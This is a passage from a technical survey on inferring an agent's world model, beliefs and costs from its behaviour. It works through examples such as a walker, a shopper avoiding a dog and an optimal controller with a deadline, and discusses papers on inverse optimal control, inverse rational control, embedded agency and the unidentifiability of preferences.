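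The algorithm offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals. For example, suppose a robot can cross the pond, climb out if it falls in, and try again. The observer tells it to cross 100 times and either fall in at most r times or fall in more than r times. Its actions show which goal it is pursuing. If the ice breaks on 2 per cent of crossings, the median number of falls is 2, so a perfect robot will choose "more than r" when r is 0 or 1, and "at most r" when r is 2 or higher. From the switch at 2, the observer can infer that the risk is between about 1.7 and 2.7 per cent, using only the robot's policy and without seeing any crossings.

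For an imperfect agent the switch is less sharp, and the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of depth 201, the error is at most 5 percentage points. Increasing the depth to 801 halves this bound. The bound doubles if the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.75), so even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle very deep goals. For rare events, the bound is larger relative to P. If P is 2 per cent, the bound at depth 201 is 1.4 percentage points, or 70 per cent of P. An agent can be competent by this definition and still know little about unlikely outcomes, including the disastrous ones that can decide whether an action is worth taking.

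Goal depth matters because an agent that is only good at immediate goals needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

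*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly observed environments, which the original did not cover, and shows that it also holds for less general agents. The original theorem shows that the information in a world model is present in an agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The more important limit is that the theorem recovers the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. The two are close when the agent is competent. An agent whose beliefs are badly wrong will usually fail the competence condition, and then the theorem no longer applies. Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own beliefs if the observer instead assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. Reddy and colleagues made much the same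 assumption about their players.

Both versions also require the agent to pursue only the goal it receives. A robot that dislikes cold water might choose "at most r" even when r is 0. An observer using the second version would conclude that the robot thinks the risk is below 0.7 per cent, when it actually knows the exact risk and made the choice because of its dislike.

### Agents that are still learning

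All these methods assume the agent's beliefs stay fixed while the observer collects data. Suppose the commuter at first thinks the ice breaks on 4 per cent of crossings, and halfway through the winter learns the true figure is 1 per cent. The commuter crosses on 14 per cent of days before the discovery and 57 per cent afterwards. An observer who pools data from the whole winter infers a belief of about 2.3 per cent, which the commuter never held.

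Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured the damage this kind of mistake does, though they inferred rewards and used only simulated agents. The agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two rewarding squares. There were 25 possible rewards, so a blind guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. Some agents had a fixed, slightly random policy, while others learned the value of each action from experience. After 181 runs, an observer who mistook a learner for a fixed agent gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent, and the opposite mistake was about as bad.

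The observer's inferences were worst at the start, when a learner behaves least like an experienced agent. Giles and Chan note that this supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them. The Lunar Lander players had 9 to 18 practice rounds. The observer did not need to know exactly how the agent learned. One family of learning rules had a setting between 0 and 1. When the agent's setting was 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent.

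Learners can even reveal things that experienced agents do not. If two buttons each produce an apple or a banana at random, an experienced agent knows that they are equivalent, so its choices don't show which fruit it likes. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. In another experiment, Giles and Chan used four rewards that differed only by shaping, which no observer could tell apart by watching an agent with a fixed policy. The observer identified the right one from how a learner's behaviour changed over 500 runs. But this observer knew the agent's learning rule and starting estimates, which nobody knows about a person.

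### When the assumed cost is wrong

The greatest danger in belief inference is that the observer is wrong about what the agent wants. The walker who turns left 73 per cent of the time shows what happens then:

| Reward the observer assumes | What the walker seems to believe |
|---|---|
| Café 2, car park 0 (correct) | The left path leads to the café and the right path to the car park |
| Café 4, car park 0 | The left path is only 50 percentage points more likely to lead to the café |
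| Café 0, car park 2 | The left path leads to the car park and the right path to the café |
| Café 1, car park 0 | No belief fits |

The first three rows fit the data perfectly. In the second, the observer overestimates how much the walker likes coffee and concludes that the walker is unsure of the way. In the third, the observer assumes the opposite of the walker's actual goal and concludes that the walker has confused the two paths. More days of the same behaviour would only make the observer more confident.

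The last row shows that a wrong reward can sometimes be detected. If the café were worth only 1, even a walker certain of the way would turn left at most 62 per cent of the time. With the reward fixed, beliefs can explain only a limited range of behaviour, whereas an unrestricted reward can explain any behaviour in any environment. If no belief fits the behaviour, something in the observer's assumptions is wrong, but it may be the noise level rather than the reward. An observer who assumes the correct reward but half the true σ makes the same mistake as in the second row. In reward inference, by contrast, an error in σ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

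Assuming the wrong cost also distorts the beliefs inferred from a controller. In the one-state system with a gain of 2, an observer who takes the cost ratio to be 4 instead of 2 will conclude that the designer believed a was 0 instead of 0.5. In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues treated the reward as known, and it penalizes speed and tilt. If some players enjoyed coming in fast, the method would attribute their speed to a misunderstanding of the physics.

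An observer who suspects such an error can test for it by changing the reward by a known amount, for example by offering the walker an extra reward of 1 for arriving at the car park. Left turns then fall from 73 to 62 per cent if the walker wants coffee and knows the way, but rise to 82 per cent if the walker wants the car park and has the paths confused. A simpler test is to show the walker a map, because only the confused walker would then turn right more often.

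## Can the environment and the cost be inferred together?

An observer can sometimes infer both the environment and the cost, but not from a constant policy in a single environment. Either the agent's behaviour must vary in a way that distinguishes the effects of the environment from those of the cost, or the observer must know enough about the task that only a few parameters are unknown.

### A deadline

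So far the one-state controller has had no end time, which makes its gain constant. Suppose instead that control stops at a time T and the cost doesn't include the final state. The gain then falls to zero as T approaches, because an error has little time left to add to the cost and is hardly worth the effort of correcting.

The speed of that fall depends on a, b and q/r separately. Substituting P = rk/b into the Riccati equation, this time without assuming that P is constant, gives

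−dk/dt = 2ak − bk² + bq/r.

The left side is the rate at which the gain falls. Here too, a and b are the values the designer believed to be correct. If the gain is constant, the left side is zero and only the ratios a/b and q/r matter, as before. If the gain varies, each moment gives a new equation, and three different gains are enough to solve for the three unknowns.

| Observed gain | Rate at which it falls | Equation |
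|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3a − 2.25b + bq/r = 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2a − b + bq/r = 2 |
| 0 | 2 | bq/r = 2 |

The last two rows give b = 2a, and the first then gives b = 1, so a = 0.5 and q/r = 2. A designer who believed that a = 0 and used a cost ratio of 4 would also start with a gain of 2, but the gain would be falling at a rate of 3 when it reached 1.

Two time units before the deadline the gain is already 1.985, so nearly all the information comes from the last two time units. If the observer knows b and measures each rate of fall to within 0.01, the error in a can be as large as 0.01 divided by the difference between the two gains used. That is 0.02 for gains of 1 and 1.5, but 0.2 for gains of 1.9 and 1.95, which is enough to shift the inferred cost ratio by about 0.8.

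The gain can stay constant even with a deadline. If the designer in this example also penalizes the final state with weight q, the best gain is exactly 2 until the end, and the observer learns nothing new.

### Recovering every matrix

Yu and Ni extend the idea to systems with many states and inputs. Their method has three steps, and for each they define an index that measures how informative the data are.

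1. The observer watches several runs from different starting states. Comparing actions with states at the same moment in each run gives the gain K(t). If the columns of X(t) are the states in the different runs, the index c_X is the lowest value that the smallest eigenvalue of X(t)X(t)ᵀ takes during the run. It is positive if the starting states differ in every direction.
2. The state follows dx/dt = (A − BK(t))x. The part of its motion that changes with K reveals B, and the rest reveals A. The index c_AB is the smallest eigenvalue of ∫ ΔK ΔKᵀ dt, where ΔK is the difference between the gain and its average over the run. With one input, any variation in the gain makes this positive. With several, the gain must vary for every combination of inputs.
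3. Once A, B and K are fixed, the condition for optimality, BᵀP(t) = RK(t), is linear in Q and R. The index c_QRH is the smallest violation of this condition that a change of unit size in Q and R can cause. If it were zero, the observer could change the cost without any effect on behaviour.

If all three indices are positive, and the observer has fixed the scale of R and knows the multiple that relates H to Q, only one combination of A, B, Q, R and H fits noiseless data. If the observer didn't know that multiple, shaping would make the costs ambiguous again whenever there are fewer inputs than states, because a change in the final cost could offset a change in the running cost.

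With noisy data, errors carry over from one step to the next and can grow at each step. The bound on the error in B contains the factor 1/(c_AB − μ), where μ is the error in the measured gain variation, and the bound for the cost has the same form. Each bound grows rapidly as its index (c_AB for B) shrinks towards the size of the noise, and below that point the bound no longer applies.

Yu and Ni tested this on a simulated system with four states and two inputs, and added about 3 per cent noise to the measurements. The dynamics error below is the sum of the relative errors in A and B.

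| Data | Dynamics error | Cost error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 runs of 2 seconds | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 8 runs of 0.2 seconds, starting five times closer to the target | 1.936 | 0.677 |
| 12 runs of 2 seconds, with only the first 0.09 seconds used for the cost | 0.066 | 0.658 |

The second test changed the length, number and starting points of the runs together, so it does not show how much the lack of gain variation contributed to the worse results. The third test is easier to interpret, because the observer recovered the dynamics about as well as in the first test but still got the cost badly wrong.

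In a simulation of two masses joined by springs, increasing the number of runs from 30 to 1,000 at the same noise level cut the dynamics error from 4.5 to 1.6 per cent and the cost error from 6.4 to 1.6 per cent. When the gain varies too little, Yu and Ni suggest combining runs that have different deadlines or different final costs.

They also compared their method with a two-step method that estimates the dynamics by ordinary system identification and then infers the cost. On a chain of six masses with noisier data, their median cost error was 5.4 per cent, against 15.5 per cent for the two-step method. Part of that advantage came from the extra restrictions they placed on the cost. With the same restrictions, the two-step method's error fell to 10 per cent.

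### The agent still knows the true model

Yu and Ni's observer starts without a model of the environment, but they assume that the agent has one and that its plan is optimal for the real A and B. Their method estimates A and B from how the state moves and then uses them to interpret the gain, so it again relies on rational expectations.

The assumption is false in an earlier example, where the designer believes that a is 0 and chooses a cost ratio of 4, but the real a is 0.5. An observer who uses the measured 0.5 gets a ratio of 2 long before the deadline, as with a constant gain. The equation gives 3 when the gain has fallen to 1, and 4 at the deadline. No constant ratio fits, so a method that assumes one will return a compromise between these values.

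This failure is useful because a drifting ratio is a sign that the designer's model was wrong. An observer who instead fits a, b and q/r to the gain alone will recover the designer's belief that a = 0 and the ratio the designer wanted, which is 4. In this small system, then, a deadline can let an observer infer a false belief and a cost together, but only if the designer knew the deadline and kept the same beliefs throughout.

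### Inferring a controller inside the brain

Neuroscientists often don't have a log of states and actions. Their recordings of brain activity may give only a noisy view of the state, and they may not know which signals are the controls. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in discrete time in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*.

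If the agent has an unlimited future, such recordings reveal only the closed-loop dynamics F = A − BK, the rule by which the state changes once control is included. For a system with one state and B = R = 1, their equations reduce to

Q = (A − F)(1/F − A).

If the state halves at every step, F is 0.5. An observer could explain this with A = 1 and Q = 0.5, with A = 0.8 and Q = 0.36, or with many other pairs.

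An observer who knows the deadline can determine both A and Q if the cost on the final state is also Q. On the last step the controller has only that cost to consider, and the state shrinks by a factor of A/(1 + Q). The first pair predicts that the state will shrink to 67 per cent of its value, and the second predicts 59 per cent. An observer who measures 67 per cent can solve the two equations to get A = 1 and Q = 0.5.

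Geadah and colleagues solve the same kind of problem with matrices, again with B and R fixed. They cannot recover B and R individually, because only the combination BR⁻¹Bᵀ affects the closed loop. For example, a strong actuator with a large penalty on its use can have the same effect as a weak one with a small penalty.

Their other remedy is to record the control signals as well. If B is known, this gives K and therefore A, leaving the ordinary problem of inferring a cost in a known environment. In both cases, they assume that the agent knows its own dynamics and sees its own state without noise, which is a stronger assumption for a brain than for an engineered controller.

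### A second environment

Moving the café can also distinguish between explanations that fit the walker's behaviour equally well in the original layout. Let x be how much more the walker values turning left than turning right, and let y be the discounted advantage of arriving at the café over arriving at the car park. In the original layout the walker turns left 73 per cent of the time, so x + y = 1. When the café moves to the right-hand path, the walker turns right 73 per cent of the time, so x − y = −1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the walker prefers the café to the car park and has no preference between turning left and turning right.

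The general argument uses the softmax model from earlier sections. In any one environment, a guess at the state values V determines the reward. If the reward is the same in two environments, then for every state and action

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′).

With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations and 20 unknown values. If the environments are identical, any V₁ equal to V₂ satisfies the equations, and the observer learns nothing. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere.

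*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and to Rolland and colleagues (2022), and notes that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. The method determines the correct reward but does not infer the environment, because the observer must already know the transition probabilities in both environments.

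It also requires the agent to know about the change. If the walker doesn't know that the café has moved, they keep turning left 73 per cent of the time, and the observer's equations become x + y = 1 and x − y = 1. These have an exact solution, x = 1 and y = 0, so the observer wrongly concludes that the walker likes left turns and is indifferent to coffee. If the walker thinks the café is equally likely to be on either path, the observer infers half the true liking for coffee and a liking for left turns that the walker doesn't have.

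In some problems, the observer needs to know only how the environment changed. Take the one-state controller with b = 1 and unknown a and q/r. The gain is 2. An experimenter then alters the plant so that a rises by 0.5, and the designer responds with a gain of 2.73. Setting the two expressions for q/r equal gives

2² − 4a = 2.73² − 5.46(a + 0.5),

so a was originally 0.5 and the cost ratio is 2. The observer has inferred an environment and a cost together.

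The result is very sensitive to what the designer knew. A designer who thinks that a has risen by only 0.25 chooses a gain of 2.35. The observer, who assumes that the designer knows the full change, then infers that a was −1.18 and that the cost ratio is 8.7. If the designer doesn't notice the change, the gain stays at 2 and the equations have no solution. A partial misunderstanding is therefore more dangerous than a complete one, because it gives the observer a wrong answer instead of no answer.

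### Choosing which environment to try

Demonstrations take time, so an experimenter would like to pick the most informative environments. Villin and colleagues give a procedure for choosing them from a fixed set. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent follows the softmax rule with a known noise level.

The observer first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights, then works out which changes in the weights would noticeably change the agent's behaviour in each environment. An environment is informative if behaviour there is sensitive to changes that could not be detected from earlier demonstrations. The observer picks the most informative environment, collects demonstrations, updates the estimate and repeats.

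Villin and colleagues prove that after the initial phase, the worst loss from using the inferred reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the set, an extra error may remain, however many demonstrations there are, if behaviour there depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

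In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the benefit of choosing depended on how the environments differed. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss:

| Source of the demonstrations | All training environments about equally different | Some much more unusual than others |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
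| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Chosen by the procedure | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Chosen, without the initial phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the first column, nearly all the improvement comes from using several environments, and choosing them carefully adds little. In the second column, choosing them carefully matters more. The initial phase, which is required for the proof, made the results slightly worse in practice.

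The researchers also used sets of 100 small mazes, each with three rewarded squares. Without the initial phase, the procedure needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly over the mazes. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every rewarded square. There the simulated agent wanders at random, which shows that it values all reachable squares equally.

A person would have to know that the goals were out of reach to behave this way. Someone who has not yet discovered the wall will walk straight towards the goal and stop at the wall, and the observer will conclude that the square where they stopped is valuable. Villin and colleagues assume that their expert behaves optimally in every environment the observer picks. They also give a weaker guarantee for suboptimal experts, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. To behave optimally, human demonstrators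 would need practice in each new environment, which would use up some of the time that choosing environments saves.

### Leaving only a few numbers open

Inverse rational control allows for an agent with false beliefs. Daptardar and colleagues write that the joint problem becomes solvable "with a sufficiently constrained model". They assume that the agent understands the task's structure, so a short list of parameters θ describes everything it believes and wants.

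The firefly task shows how an observer can use such a list to separate beliefs from preferences. An animal that overestimates its movements will stop short by a fixed fraction of the distance. An animal that dislikes effort might stop at the near edge of the rewarded zone whatever the distance, and skip remote targets. If every firefly appeared at the same distance, the observer could confuse the two. Varying the distance lets the observer tell them apart, but only because they have already ruled out stranger explanations, such as a preference for stopping early when the target is far away.

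Two obstacles remain. The observer has to know the best policy for every candidate θ, and the animal's choices depend on sensory impressions that nobody else can see. Kwon and colleagues deal with these as follows:

1. They train a neural network to perform the task, drawing new values of θ for each episode and giving them to the network as an input. The trained network approximates the best policy for any θ, so the observer does not have to solve the control problem again for every guess.
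2. For a trial value of θ, they generate many sequences of sensory impressions that the agent might have had, given where it really was.
3. From each sequence they calculate what the agent would have believed about its position at every moment. They use an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems.
4. They adjust θ to make the recorded actions and the generated impressions as probable as possible, then return to the second step.

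With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time steps each, the recovered parameters closely matched the true ones. Daptardar and colleagues had earlier tested both the full two-dimensional task and a simpler version in which the agent could only move left or right along a line, or stop. They recovered the parameters to within the error expected from limited data and reconstructed how the agent's beliefs about the firefly's position changed during a trial.

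Both groups tested their methods on simulated agents of the kind the methods assume. This was a sensible first test, since nobody knows a monkey's true θ, but it doesn't show whether a real animal is such an agent. The procedure always returns the θ of some rational agent, whether or not the animal is one. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to real data would not show that the animal belongs to their class of models, and they recommend enlarging the class where necessary. But each new parameter makes it harder to distinguish beliefs from preferences.

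### Poor eyesight or cheap effort?

Both methods need a record of the agent's actions. In human movement, the action is a pattern of muscle activation, but a camera records only where the hand goes. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) infer parameters from the movement alone.

Without the actions or the agent's beliefs, the observer cannot predict the next position from the present one, because the person's whole history of glimpses and guesses affects what happens next. Straub and colleagues therefore treat the position and the belief as one combined state. At each step they do the following:

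1. They predict the next position and belief together, using a linear approximation of the dynamics.
2. They check how probable the observed position was under that prediction.
3. They use the observed position to update their estimate of what the person believes.

Multiplying the probabilities from the second step gives the likelihood of the whole movement for a given set of parameters. A computer then searches for the parameters that maximise this likelihood.

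The evaluation covered two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, as well as navigation and reaching tasks from research on human behaviour. The most instructive test is the light-dark problem, in which an agent can locate itself accurately only in a lit area away from its goal. A detour through the light takes effort but makes the goal easier to reach afterwards. An agent that makes a long detour may see badly in the dark, or it may not mind the effort. The method could tell these explanations apart by using the whole path, including what the agent did after reaching the light.

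The observer supplies the form of the dynamics, the cost and the agent's belief updates, and leaves only some of their parameters unknown. Straub and colleagues also use one function to describe both how the body really moves and how the agent expects it to move, so the agent can be uncertain about where it is but not mistaken about what its actions do. The method of Kwon and colleagues can represent that mistake.

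### How people infer beliefs and desires

Kwon and colleagues describe inverse rational control as a form of theory of mind, the psychologists' term for understanding others by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Bayesian theory of mind is a model of how people do this, in which an observer considers many combinations of beliefs and desires, calculates how well each explains what someone did, and weights the result by how plausible that combination was beforehand.

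In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested the model with animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. There are three kinds of food truck, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from the student at first. In one animation the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building. They infer both a preference for a truck that never appears and a belief that turned out to be false.

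Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find. The model's ratings closely matched theirs. The match was worse for a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were and for one in which walking had no cost.

The detour is informative for the same reason as the trip into the light. A student who already knew what was behind the building would have had no reason to look. But the experiment only measures whether the model agrees with human viewers, who may share a mistaken interpretation. The setting is also very restricted, because the viewer knows the map, the possible trucks and what the student can see from each place. The only unknowns are the student's preferences and what the student expected in one parking spot.

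When two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, which one the observer favours depends entirely on prior assumptions. The walker may want coffee and know the way, or want the car park and confuse the paths. If the observer starts out 90 per cent sure of the first explanation and 10 per cent sure of the second, those figures will be the same after a thousand days of watching.

### Recognising a goal without explaining it

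Sometimes an observer needs to know only which of several goals an agent is pursuing. GRAIL, a goal-recognition method from 2026, learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from examples of behaviour for that goal. It then calculates how probable a new agent's first actions are under each policy and picks the goal that fits best.

As with other forms of imitation learning, the observer doesn't have to assume that the agent plans well. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, recordings of the driver's trips to work will include the detour, and the learned policy for "going to work" will reproduce it. A method that compared the driver with a perfect planner might infer from the same detour that the driver was going somewhere else.

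But a copied policy cannot predict what the driver will do after learning that the bridge is open. GRAIL also needs examples for every goal and cannot recognise a goal that is missing from its list.

### What each method still takes as known

| Method | What the observer infers | What the observer takes as known | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ni | Dynamics and cost | Linear-quadratic form, the deadline, the ratio of H to Q | The true dynamics |
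| Geadah and colleagues, with a deadline | A and Q | Linear-quadratic form, B, R, the deadline, final price equal to Q | The true dynamics and its own state |
| Cao, Cohen and Szpruch; Rolland and colleagues | Reward, up to a constant | Every environment, the discount factor, the choice rule | Every environment in which it acts |
| Villin and colleagues | Weights on reward features | All available environments, the features, the noise level | Each environment the observer picks |
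| Kwon and colleagues; Daptardar and colleagues | Parameters of the internal model and the reward | The real task, the form of the agent's model and reward, how it updates its beliefs | The structure of the task, but not necessarily its parameters |
| Straub and colleagues | Perceptual uncertainty, costs and other parameters | The form of the dynamics, the cost and the belief updates | How its actions affect the world, but not exactly where it is |
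| Bayesian theory of mind | Beliefs about hidden facts, and preferences | The map, the options, what the agent can see, prior probabilities | The map, but not what is out of sight |
| GRAIL | Which goal the agent is pursuing | A list of goals, with examples of behaviour for each | Whatever the agents in the examples knew |

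## What makes an open, complex world harder than a wrong parameter?

All the remedies so far assume that the observer has the right list of states, actions and candidate costs, and only has to determine the parameter values. A deadline, a second environment or a set of known goals can help determine those values, but none of them adds a state, action or cost the observer left off the list.

### A dog that is not on the map

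A shopper walks home from the market every evening. The observer's map shows two routes, a main road that takes 10 minutes and a canal path that takes 15. The shopper takes the canal path on 73 per cent of evenings.

A dog that is not on the map is loose on the main road on 80 per cent of evenings, and the shopper can see from the market whether it is there. Each minute of walking has a cost of 0.4, so the canal path, which takes five minutes longer, has an extra cost of 2. Passing the dog has a cost of 4. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the shopper takes the canal path on 88 per cent of evenings when the dog is loose and 12 per cent when it is indoors, or 73 per cent of evenings overall.

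The observer knows only the walking times and concludes that the shopper enjoys walking, valuing each extra minute at about 0.2, when the true value is −0.4. Measuring the roads more precisely would not correct the sign, because every number on the map is already right.

Observing the shopper in a second environment reveals this error but doesn't correct it. Suppose a diversion lengthens the canal path to 20 minutes. The observer expects the shopper to take it on 88 per cent of evenings, but the shopper does so on only 40 per cent. The observer then adds a liking for the canal itself to the model, which now fits both sets of data exactly if the canal is worth 2.4 and each minute subtracts 0.28. Later, the diversion ends and the dog's owner moves away. The shopper now takes the canal path on 12 per cent of evenings, but the observer still predicts 73 per cent.

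An observer can sometimes notice that a state is missing. If the dog is loose for weeks at a time, the shopper's choices come in long runs that the observer can't explain from the map. But the runs could equally come from the weather or a friend's working hours. And if the dog is loose at random, the original log looks the same as one from a shopper who likes the canal and has no dog to avoid.

Information about actions can also be missing or wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, point out that if an observer thinks someone can take an action that they can't, the observer may infer a strong wish to avoid it. Suppose the main road has steps and a shopper is pushing a pram. An observer who thinks the shopper could take that road will infer that the shopper dislikes it. Video makes this harder because it isn't divided into actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked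 and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that video doesn't record.

The observer's list can also omit what a person knew. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed. To an observer who ignores that mistake, the person appears to like walks, much as the driver who was wrong about the bridge appeared to dislike bridges.

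### Too much world to hold in mind

Adding the dog to the map would solve the first problem, but no agent inside the world can list everything in it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in mind. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in, so it is smaller than that world and cannot store a detailed model of it. Standard Bayesian reasoning rules out possible worlds that the evidence contradicts, but it has to start from a list that includes the true world, and neither the shopper nor the observer has such a list.

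An observer can predict well even when none of its hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian's predictions are never much worse than those of the best hypothesis it considers. If that hypothesis started with a probability of one in a thousand, the total shortfall in natural log probability is at most 6.9, no matter how long the record is. But there is no such guarantee for quantities the observer never sees directly, such as costs.

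The observer's opinion may not even settle. Suppose the dog is loose on only half the evenings, so that the shopper uses each route equally often. The observer compares two hypotheses, that the longer walk is worth 1 more to the shopper than the shorter one and that it is worth 1 less. Each evening on the canal path multiplies the odds in favour of a liking for walks by 2.7, and each evening on the main road divides them by 2.7. Over 100 evenings, it is ordinary for one route to be used ten more times than the other, and that difference makes one hypothesis 22,000 times as probable as the other. Later the difference reverses, and the observer becomes just as sure of the opposite.

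The shopper has to simplify as well. They may think of a dozen side streets as "slow" because two of them were. If the other ten are not slow, an observer who infers beliefs street by street will report ten false beliefs about streets the shopper has never thought about individually. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) adds that an agent in such a world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep updating an approximate one. The shopper may therefore never reach the stage that the commuter at the pond reached, where behavior became consistent after the true risk was learned.

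Even a shopper with a perfect map may not know the shortest route. Six errands can be done in 720 orders, and a shopper who has tried only a few may take a longer route without having found a shorter one. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. An observer who assumes perfect planning would conclude that the shopper has a false belief about some street on the detour or likes going that way.

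### Where the shopper ends

The heater's wiring diagram showed which signals went in and out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that embedded agents have no such well-defined channels. Suppose the shopper follows directions from a phone that wrongly shows the main road as closed. If the observer counts the phone as part of the agent, the agent has a false belief about the road. If the observer counts it as part of the environment, the agent has a true belief that following the phone usually saves time. Both descriptions fit the log, but they differ in what the observer can infer when the battery runs out. If the phone was part of the environment, the observer can ask what the shopper will do without directions, but if it was part of the agent, the agent itself has changed and the old data may no longer apply.

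*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the boundary between an agent and its environment can plausibly be drawn in many places for nearly all agents, and that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices such as where to draw that boundary. The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* likewise treats the boundary as part of our model of the world rather than part of the world itself.

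The essay also shows that agreeing on a boundary doesn't settle what the cost applies to. The shopper might want to be out of the dog's reach (a preference about the environment), to avoid seeing it (observations), to feel calm (internal states), or simply to turn left at the market (actions). A screen that hid the dog without restraining it would separate the first two, because only a shopper who minds seeing the dog would go back to the main road. Without such a test, one can usually construct preferences of several types that produce the same behaviour. For a thermostat, according to the essay, it is equally simple to say that it aims at a certain sensor reading or at a certain internal state.

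### Neighbours who adapt

We can replace the dog with a charity collector who wants to meet the shopper and learns from experience where to stand. Meeting the collector costs the shopper 4, and the canal path still costs an extra 2. If the shopper always used one route, the collector would wait there. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither person can do better by changing their behaviour alone, the shopper takes each route half the time and the collector stands on the main road 75 per cent of the time. Both routes then cost the shopper 3 on average.

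Suppose roadworks raise the extra cost of the canal path from 2 to 3. In the new equilibrium, the shopper still uses each route half the time, because the collector could exploit any other mixture by waiting on the route used more often. The shopper's higher cost instead changes the collector's behaviour, and the collector now stands on the main road 87.5 per cent of the time. An observer who treats the collector's habits as a fixed feature of the main road will wrongly predict that the shopper abandons the canal.

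When the environment contains other agents, it may be impossible to include the truth in the list of hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road that is still under construction, where the builders see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be accurate. An observer who publishes forecasts of the shopper's route is in a similar position if the shopper reads them to avoid the collector.

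*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a more formal example. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, which is about the broadest set anyone has proposed. But no computer can run AIXI itself, so the set excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe reflective oracles, a construction that lets such agents reason about one another by randomising wherever a paradox would arise, but it requires agents with unlimited computing power.

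### A reason the observer has no word for

Perhaps the shopper walks by the canal because they promised a dying friend to keep an eye on her garden. The observer builds candidate costs out of minutes, slopes, traffic and scenery, and no combination of these can represent a promise. The closest fit is a bonus for passing a certain point on the path, which matches the shopper's behavior until a new owner paves over the garden. The observer would then predict that the visits will continue, but the shopper may feel released from the promise and stop.

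The shopper may not know in advance either. Demski and Garrabrant discuss ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that the things it values do not appear in its improved model of the world. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Alice has preferences about a three-dimensional world and then learns that the world has four dimensions. Her preferences assign no value to four-dimensional states, so an observer cannot infer how she values them until she decides how to extend her preferences.

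Most discoveries do not have this effect. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, people value things such as tables and chairs, not quarks, and can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. The problem arises only when the change affects the concepts that define someone's goal, as when a promise concerns a garden that no longer exists.

### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the observer overcomes all this, gets every state and action right, and knows exactly what the shopper would do in any situation. The observer still does not know how the shopper turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much this matters.

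They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and p is a planner, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner can simply return π whatever the reward. These are a few of the pairs that fit the shopper:

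| How the shopper chooses | What the shopper wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the options sensibly | A short walk without the dog | Shut the dog indoors |
| Ignores the reward | Nothing | Nothing |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the steps they take | Keep them to those steps |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the steps they take | Prevent every step |
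| Makes the worst possible plan | A long walk past the dog | Let the dog out |

All five predict the same behaviour in every town, so watching the shopper in more environments cannot tell them apart. This differs from the shaping ambiguity, which a second environment can remove.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

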